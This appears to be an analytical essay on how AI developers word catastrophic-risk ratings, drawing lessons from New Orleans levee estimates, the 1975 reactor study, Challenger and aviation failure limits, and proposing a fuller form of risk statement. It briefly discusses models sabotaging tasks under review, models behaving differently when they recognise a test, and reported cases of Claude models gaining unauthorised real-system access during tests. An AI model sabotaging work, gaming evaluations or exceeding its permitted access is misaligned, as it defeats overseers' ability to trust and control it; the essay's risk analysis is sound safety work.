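In an invented example, a company gives a model 10,000 sensitive tasks a year, the model sabotages one in a million, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of the sabotage. The chance of at least one uncaught case is about 1 in 1,000 a year. The company then reads that the risk is low, gives the model 100,000 such tasks a year and cuts back on review, so that reviewers catch only half of the sabotage. The chance rises to about 1 in 20, although the model has not changed.

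The levee effect makes each flood more expensive but not more frequent. In this example, the company's trust makes the harmful event more frequent, and greater access could also make each event worse, so the two effects would multiply.

Developers may be the first to face this problem, because they use their models before anyone else can. According to SC Media, Anthropic's staff were heavily using an unreleased model, Model 2, to write software and automate engineering. Axios reports that the company had no plan to release it. There is no evidence that a rating caused Anthropic to relax its oversight, and the company cites monitoring of internal use as one of its reasons for the rating. If a rating depends on monitoring, it should not be used to justify reducing that monitoring.

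One objection to this part of the analogy is that a company can withdraw a model or restore human review within days, while New Orleans could not move its houses when engineers learned that the levees were low. Being able to reverse course limits the damage if the harm builds up slowly and someone notices. It helps much less if the harm is sudden or the organisation no longer employs the people who used to do the work.

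### How AI risks differ from storms

Unlike storms, people who want to misuse a model adapt to the defenses against them. They try different prompts, share the ones that work and switch to another company's model if none do. Their chance of success therefore depends on how they respond to the safeguards, so successful attacks can't have a stable return period. A public claim that a safeguard works may even attract people who want to break it. On the other hand, good safeguards can discourage attackers from trying at all, whereas levees don't make storms less likely.

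Misalignment also complicates testing, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. The Corps' planners had trouble measuring surges, but their measurements did not affect the surges.

The planners also had 42 hurricanes to work from. There is no record of AI catastrophes, and the rates of smaller incidents depend heavily on what one counts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Four in 481 million is less than one in 100 million, while the UK institute's 9 in 43 is about one in five.

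Most of those 481 million transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the model had no opportunity to do harm outside its test, but the institute's runs were hacking exercises with a live connection. Neither rate can be converted into a yearly chance of disaster.

This lack of a record weakens the analogy in one way, because AI companies have no figure like 1-in-200 that could be misquoted. It also makes their verbal ratings less solid than they may sound. Mowshowitz calls such ratings "a function of vibes", meaning that Anthropic collects a lot of evidence and then makes a judgement. He still thinks most of the resulting decisions are good, and he tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk is still low.

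Finally, the geography of New Orleans limited how much harm one flood could do, whereas AI harm may have no natural upper limit short of the whole population. Suppose that each year there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people and a one-in-a-million chance of one that kills 100 million. The smaller accident accounts for one expected death a year and the larger for 100. When the possible harm is this large, the small chance that a "low" rating leaves open may be the most important part of the risk, and treating it as zero would be a much worse mistake than it was for a levee. Many AI harms are much more limited, and the comparison with a flood works better for those.

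### Who answers for a mistaken claim

In January 2008 a federal judge, Stanwood Duval, dismissed New Orleans residents' claims against the Corps over the breached drainage canal walls. He relied on the Flood Control Act of 1928, which provides that "no liability of any kind" shall fall on the United States for damage from floods or flood waters.

Residents did better at first with a separate claim about the Mississippi River–Gulf Outlet, a shipping channel east of the city that the Corps had allowed to widen. Duval ruled against the Corps in 2009, and an appeals court upheld the decision in March 2012. The court reversed itself that September because federal law also protects the government from suits over decisions that involve policy judgement.

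Those cases concerned what the Corps had built and maintained. A suit over what it had told people would have faced another obstacle, because the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows some negligence suits against the government, excludes claims that arise from misrepresentation. A resident who could prove that the 200-year figure was wrong and had persuaded them to stay would probably still have had no remedy.

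AI companies do not have that protection. California's SB 53 forbids developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The rule exempts statements that were in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, so the law does not compensate people harmed by a misleading claim.

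If a similar rule had applied to the Corps, the good-faith exemption would probably have covered the 1962 estimate, which was a sensible use of thin evidence. The assurances on the budget sheets after 1994 would have been harder to defend, because by then the District had written that protection appeared deficient in places. For AI, a rating such as "low" is hard to prove false when the company has not defined it. The rule applies to the developer's own statement, so a company would not normally be responsible for a journalist who left out the conditions.

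State governments are already challenging a broader kind of safety claim in court. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

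The suits concern harm to individual users, and the courts have not decided whether the allegations are true. But the suits address implied assurance more directly than the Katrina cases did, because they depend partly on what the company led people to believe. If the states win, companies will have a stronger reason to state the limits of a safety claim next to the claim, but they might also say less about safety. A court can order compensation only after the harm, and a company can pay only what it has, which would be a small part of the loss in a large enough catastrophe.

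## Whether to publish a number, and how to word it

The threat of a lawsuit may push companies towards claims that nobody can prove wrong, such as a rating of "low". A claim that the risk is below 1 in 1,000 a year is easier to challenge, because outsiders can ask how the company arrived at the figure and compare it with other figures.

### The case for a numerical limit

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that AI companies should set limits on the probability and severity of harm, but should not yet base decisions on those limits alone. One of their reasons for setting them is that the public cares about harm to people, which these limits address directly, while capability thresholds are only a proxy for it.

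Stating limits in the same units also lets people compare different dangers. Suppose a company's biology threshold in effect allows a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an event that kills 1,000 people, while its cybersecurity threshold allows a 1-in-100,000 chance of an equally deadly event. The company is probably spending its safety budget badly, but nobody could tell from thresholds that only describe what the models can do.

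A limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that its results are acceptable after seeing them. It also leaves engineers free to find better safeguards, whereas a rule requiring a particular safeguard may soon become outdated.

Koessler and colleagues think governments are the most legitimate choice to set the limit, but practice in other industries gives them little guidance. Many regulators accept a one-in-a-million yearly chance of death for an individual. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, accepted limits range from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. The illustrative AI limit from Buhl and colleagues, one in ten million, is within that range, but the strictest limit in the range is ten thousand times lower.

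### The case against

The strongest objection to publishing a number is that nobody can estimate these risks well. There are few past incidents to learn from, and there may be dangers nobody has thought of. The relevant knowledge is also divided, since companies know what their models can do and governments know more about potential attackers.

A limit also gives a company a reason to produce an estimate just below it. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the estimate among several assessors, so that none of them knows what answer would keep the combined estimate under the limit. For a biological attack, one might judge the chance that an attacker comes up with a workable idea, another the chance of obtaining the materials, and so on through five steps. Dividing the estimate helps only if the assessors don't all err in the same direction, because multiplying their estimates also multiplies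 their errors.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) adds that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create "a false sense of precision", especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk. This weakens the argument that numbers make risks easier to compare. Estimates for cyberattacks and loss of control may both come out at 1 in 1,000, even if the first draws on thousands of real crimes and the second on no real cases. The paper lists how to present such estimates as an unsolved problem. The European code of practice lets companies choose how to present them, and allows a score as vague as "moderate".

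Experts are divided on how much authority to give the numbers. In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 specialists how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 to 2:

| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Companies may downplay risks to stay within a risk threshold | 1.44 |
| Reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking | 1.23 |
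| Risk thresholds should inform decisions to release a model | 1.22 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| Crossing a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as no release | 0.00 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Nearly a third of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical. The survey measures expert opinion, which is weaker evidence than a record of how thresholds have worked. It also included no question about whether thresholds were a good idea. Jonas Schuett also co-wrote the 2024 paper.

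Koessler and colleagues reach a similar compromise. They propose that companies use risk limits to help choose capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds, which are easier to test. If risk estimates improve, companies could rely more on the limits.

### Reducing risk as far as is reasonable

Safety engineers have another way to decide when a system is safe enough. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that safety cases for AI mostly argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that tests are only one part of the argument for an aircraft's safety. They also doubt that many of their field's quantitative methods will work for AI.

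They note a problem with multiplying probability by severity. If a disaster could destroy humanity, its severity is effectively infinite, so even a negligible chance makes the risk infinite and the calculation gives no guidance. They also briefly discuss a principle from British regulation, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The owner keeps reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

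ALARP sets no fixed risk threshold, but applying it still requires estimates of probability. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and halves the chance of an attack that would kill 1,000 people. If that chance starts at 1 in 10,000 a year, the safeguard prevents an average of 0.05 deaths a year, at $200 million per death prevented, and the company may call the cost disproportionate. If the chance starts at 1 in 100 a year, the safeguard prevents an average of five deaths a year, at $2 million per death prevented, and the company would find it hard to refuse. A company that can't tell which case it is in can't apply ALARP reliably either.

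In practice regulators combine the two. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a plant's risk to a member of the public unacceptable if the annual chance of death is above 1 in 10,000, and broadly acceptable if it is below 1 in a million. Between those limits, regulators can use a principle like ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") to require the operator to keep looking for improvements. The experts in the 2024 survey supported a similar arrangement for AI, with an average score of 0.90.

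### What people understand by "low"

A company that uses words instead of numbers can still be misread. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. He then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

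The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives phrases such as "very unlikely" official numerical meanings. In 2009, David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por tested how members of the public interpreted these phrases in sentences from the panel's reports. Readers disagreed widely about what the phrases meant, and on average they gave them probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, so they took "very unlikely" to mean something more likely than the panel did. Their interpretations were closer to the official meanings when the numbers appeared beside the words.

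This result complicates the worry about false reassurance, because someone who reads "very low" as closer to the middle of the scale will think the risk is higher than the company meant. But readers differ so much that others may take the same words to mean no risk at all. The lowest category on the climate scale is "less than 1 per cent", so the experiment is weak evidence of how people would read "one in a million". Giving only a number doesn't solve the problem either, as the studies of flood odds showed.

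Three cases from engineering show what can happen when an organisation does publish a number.

### The reactor study of 1975

In October 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a large study of the chance of reactor accidents. The press release put the annual chance that someone living near a plant would die in a reactor accident at one in five billion. After Congressman Morris Udall expressed misgivings, the NRC asked a group led by Harold Lewis, a University of California professor, to review the study.

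The group praised the method but thought the study greatly understated its margins of error. It could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. It was harsher about the executive summary, which it called "a poor description of the contents". Harold Lewis told the NRC that the study's authors had written the summary as a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks.

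The NRC accepted the criticism in January 1979, in a statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress. It withdrew its endorsement of the summary and no longer regarded the figure for overall risk as reliable. Yet it supported wider use of the method, under new rules for its staff:

- They could not compare nuclear power with other dangers using the overall results unless they also indicated the wide uncertainty.
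- They had to point out how hard it is to be confident in a probability far below anything experience can confirm.
- They could use the estimates to compare one design with another, as long as they considered the criticisms.
- They had to send the critique to everyone known to have the study, and to enclose it with any future copy of the summary.

The rule about designs makes sense because some errors cancel in a comparison. If two estimates are both ten times too low, their ratio is still correct. For the same reason, an AI company may have better grounds for saying that risk rose from the last model to the new one than for giving either model's risk as a number.

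The NRC itself had not been careful with the study. A survey of its documents, which the staff lawyer Stephen Lewis (1979) circulated, found that the study had played a substantive role in only a few licensing matters, but that most of the regulators' letters about it did not properly qualify the uncertainties.

People overstated even the correction when they repeated it. The following week, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, the presenter told viewers that the NRC had withdrawn its endorsement of the 1975 report, although the agency had disowned only the summary and the overall figure. The NRC had to tell one correspondent that it still supported the study.

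### Two estimates for the space shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA's managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

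NASA had argued that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The range safety officer, who was responsible for protecting the public from stray rockets, had instead counted failures and found 121 in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate slightly below 1 in 100 might be possible with mature designs and special care.

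Before the first loss, the shuttle's record could not have settled whether the engineers or the managers were right. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss, which had a 79 per cent chance of happening at the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 and a chance of nearly 100 per cent at the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. The loss on the 25th flight strongly favoured the engineers, because at least one loss in 25 flights is about 900 times as likely at their estimate as at the managers'. In all, NASA flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, or about one loss per 68 flights.

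This is good evidence for using numbers, because if both groups had called the risk "low", nobody would have noticed that they disagreed by a factor of a thousand. But the case also shows that a precise figure can be wishful thinking. Feynman thought the worst effect of the managers' figure was that it encouraged ordinary citizens to fly as if the shuttle were an airliner. Christa McAuliffe, a teacher, died on Challenger, though Feynman thought she was probably more aware of the true risk than NASA's managers suggested.

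### Aviation's one in a billion

The best-known figure in aviation safety is one in a billion per flight hour. In the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), it applies separately to each "catastrophic failure condition", meaning a failure of the aircraft's systems that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. It is easy to mistake this figure for the chance of a crash.

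According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the goal for all of an aircraft's systems together was less than one accident in 10 million hours. Engineers assumed that a large aircraft had about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so they divided the goal by 100, which gave one in a billion hours for each condition. A passenger who takes one in a billion as the chance of any fatal system failure therefore underestimates the risk the goal allows by a factor of 100. If airliners flew 50 million hours a year, the goal would allow up to five such accidents a year, while the limit for a single failure condition would allow one every 20 years.

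The limit does not cover everything that can go wrong with an aircraft. Separate rules deal with its structure, its natural behaviour in a stall, and engine parts that burst through their casing. The FAA also exempts some emergency evacuation equipment and requires particular design features or reliability tests instead, because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate a probability.

Butler and Finelli's arithmetic shows that no manufacturer could demonstrate a one-in-a-billion probability of failure by test flights alone. The FAA therefore starts by requiring a design in which no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe. The manufacturer then analyses combinations of failures and has to justify its assumptions and data. The FAA generally considers a calculation insufficient by itself. The FAA's finding also assumes that the aircraft is built, flown and maintained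 according to approved procedures.

The FAA defines each of its verbal ratings in two ways. "Extremely improbable" means that a failure has a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour, and that nobody expects it to happen during the working life of all aircraft of that type. "Extremely remote" covers probabilities above that, up to about one in ten million, and means the failure may happen a few times across all those aircraft. Ordinary readers could not guess which phrase is stronger, but they can look up the definitions.

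AI companies could start defining their terms this way now, but they would find the numbers much harder to support than aviation does, because aviation has decades of flight records and its designs change slowly.

### A form of words

These cases, together with New Orleans, suggest eight things that a public statement about a rare disaster should include.

| What to state | Why |
|---|---|
| The event | People used the chance of a storm as the chance that the levees would fail. |
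| The period or exposure | General Strock's "99.5 percent" lost the words "in any year". |
| The conditions | The New Orleans figure assumed finished walls at full height. |
| The causes left out | Aviation's limit excludes burst engines, and the levee figure excluded weak soil. |
| The present state of the safeguards | Anthropic gave a rating while filters were missing from part of its system. |
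| The uncertainty | The reactor study understated its margins of error, and NASA's figure may have been a goal. |
| The consequences if the limit is passed | A return period does not tell residents how deep the water will be. |
| The date or change that ends the claim | The Corps was still using a 1962 estimate in 2005. |

Most people will hear only the first sentence, so the event, the period and the most important omission should all be in it.

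The evidence for this form is uneven. In the historical cases, each omitted item was something people needed to know, and in several cases somebody drew the wrong conclusion. The cases do not show that a fuller statement would have prevented these mistakes, and Bell and Tobin's work in Texas suggests that people can understand a flood risk without wanting to act on it. The choice of eight items is a judgement. Researchers could test the form cheaply by giving one group of readers the short claim and another the full one, then asking both groups what could still go wrong.

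### The New Orleans claim rewritten

The Corps claimed that the finished levees would give New Orleans about 200-year protection. The version below is dated June 2004 and uses only what the Corps knew or could have known by then.

> A hurricane worse than the one we designed the New Orleans levees for has about a 1-in-7 chance of striking in the next 30 years, and the levees could also fail in a weaker storm. That figure comes from a 1962 estimate of 1 in 200 a year, which we based on 42 hurricanes. The chance that water will come over the levees is probably higher now in some places, because the ground has sunk and newer records include stronger storms, but we can't yet say how much higher. The estimate assumes the levees are finished and at full height, but some sections are unfinished and others are a foot or more too low. It leaves out flooding from rain and the chance, which we have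 not calculated, that a wall breaks before water reaches the top. If the levees fail, water could stand many feet deep in the city for weeks, and people who stay after officials tell them to leave may die. This statement expires on 1 June 2005, or earlier if a hurricane, a new survey or a new surge study changes the estimate.

The number of hurricanes and the low sections are on record, and the 1-in-7 figure is calculated from the 1-in-200 estimate. That estimate combines records with the planners' judgement about how to extend them. "Probably higher in some places" is also a judgement, because the Corps' 1993 pilot study had given mixed results.

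The sentence about walls breaking is the most open to a charge of hindsight. The Corps' engineers trusted their walls to hold against water below the design level, so they might have called the warning alarmist. But they did not need to believe a break was likely to write that they had not calculated the chance of one. The sentence could also have mattered most, because it would have warned people not to treat a weaker hurricane as safe.

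### An AI claim rewritten

Suppose a company announces that its new model, Model M, "poses a low risk of catastrophic cyber misuse". Everything in the fuller version of this statement is invented as an example.

> We estimate about a 1-in-300 chance that, in the year after release, someone will use Model M for a cyberattack that does more than $1 billion of damage, not counting attacks with a stolen copy of the model. Our nine experts' estimates ran from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 50. We count only attacks that would have failed without an AI model of this kind, and we leave out harm that the model might do without anyone asking it to. The estimate assumes that our filters run on every account, but on 1 March they ran on all accounts except those of 40 security firms. The filters stopped all 598 attacks in our tests, so we are 95 per cent confident that they miss fewer than 1 in 200 attacks of the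 kinds we tried. Attackers may find other kinds. An attack this large could close hospitals for days. If our estimate rises above 1 in 100, we will switch off the model's hacking abilities within a day and inform the regulator. This statement expires on 1 June, or earlier if we retrain the model, give it new tools or learn of a way past the filters.

The test result and the number of exempt accounts are evidence that an auditor could check. The 1-in-300 estimate is an expert judgement based partly on the tests, which cannot confirm it. The limit of 1 in 100 is a value judgement, and the company's customers and neighbours might reasonably want a say in it.

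With numbers instead of the word "low", readers can also see that the company chose to apply its limit to its best estimate. That estimate is below the limit, but its most worried expert's estimate is twice the limit. A regulator who applied the limit to the top of the range would not let the company release the model, though either policy is defensible.

The baseline also matters. Koessler and colleagues recommend counting the extra risk that a model causes, in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in shark attack deaths. But if the baseline includes rival models, the total risk can grow unnoticed, which Ziosi and colleagues describe as a "boiling frog" dynamic. The statement about Model M therefore compares it with a world that has no such models. If ten companies each released a model with a separate 1-in-300 annual risk, the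 chance of at least one such attack in a year would be about 1 in 30.

A company may have reasons to publish less than this. Naming the exempt firms would make them targets, and describing what the filters miss would help attackers. The company could give those details to a regulator and tell the public only that exceptions exist. It may also fear that an honest estimate of 1 in 300 will look worse than a competitor's "low". That fear is reasonable, and it is a reason to require every company to use the same form.

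Sometimes any honest range would be too wide to help. If experts' estimates of the chance that a model will deliberately cause a disaster run from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million, averaging them would create the kind of false precision Ziosi and colleagues warn about. The company can instead follow the FAA's approach to evacuation equipment and commit to specific safeguards that outsiders can inspect. The rest of the form still applies, with "we have no useful estimate" in place of the number.
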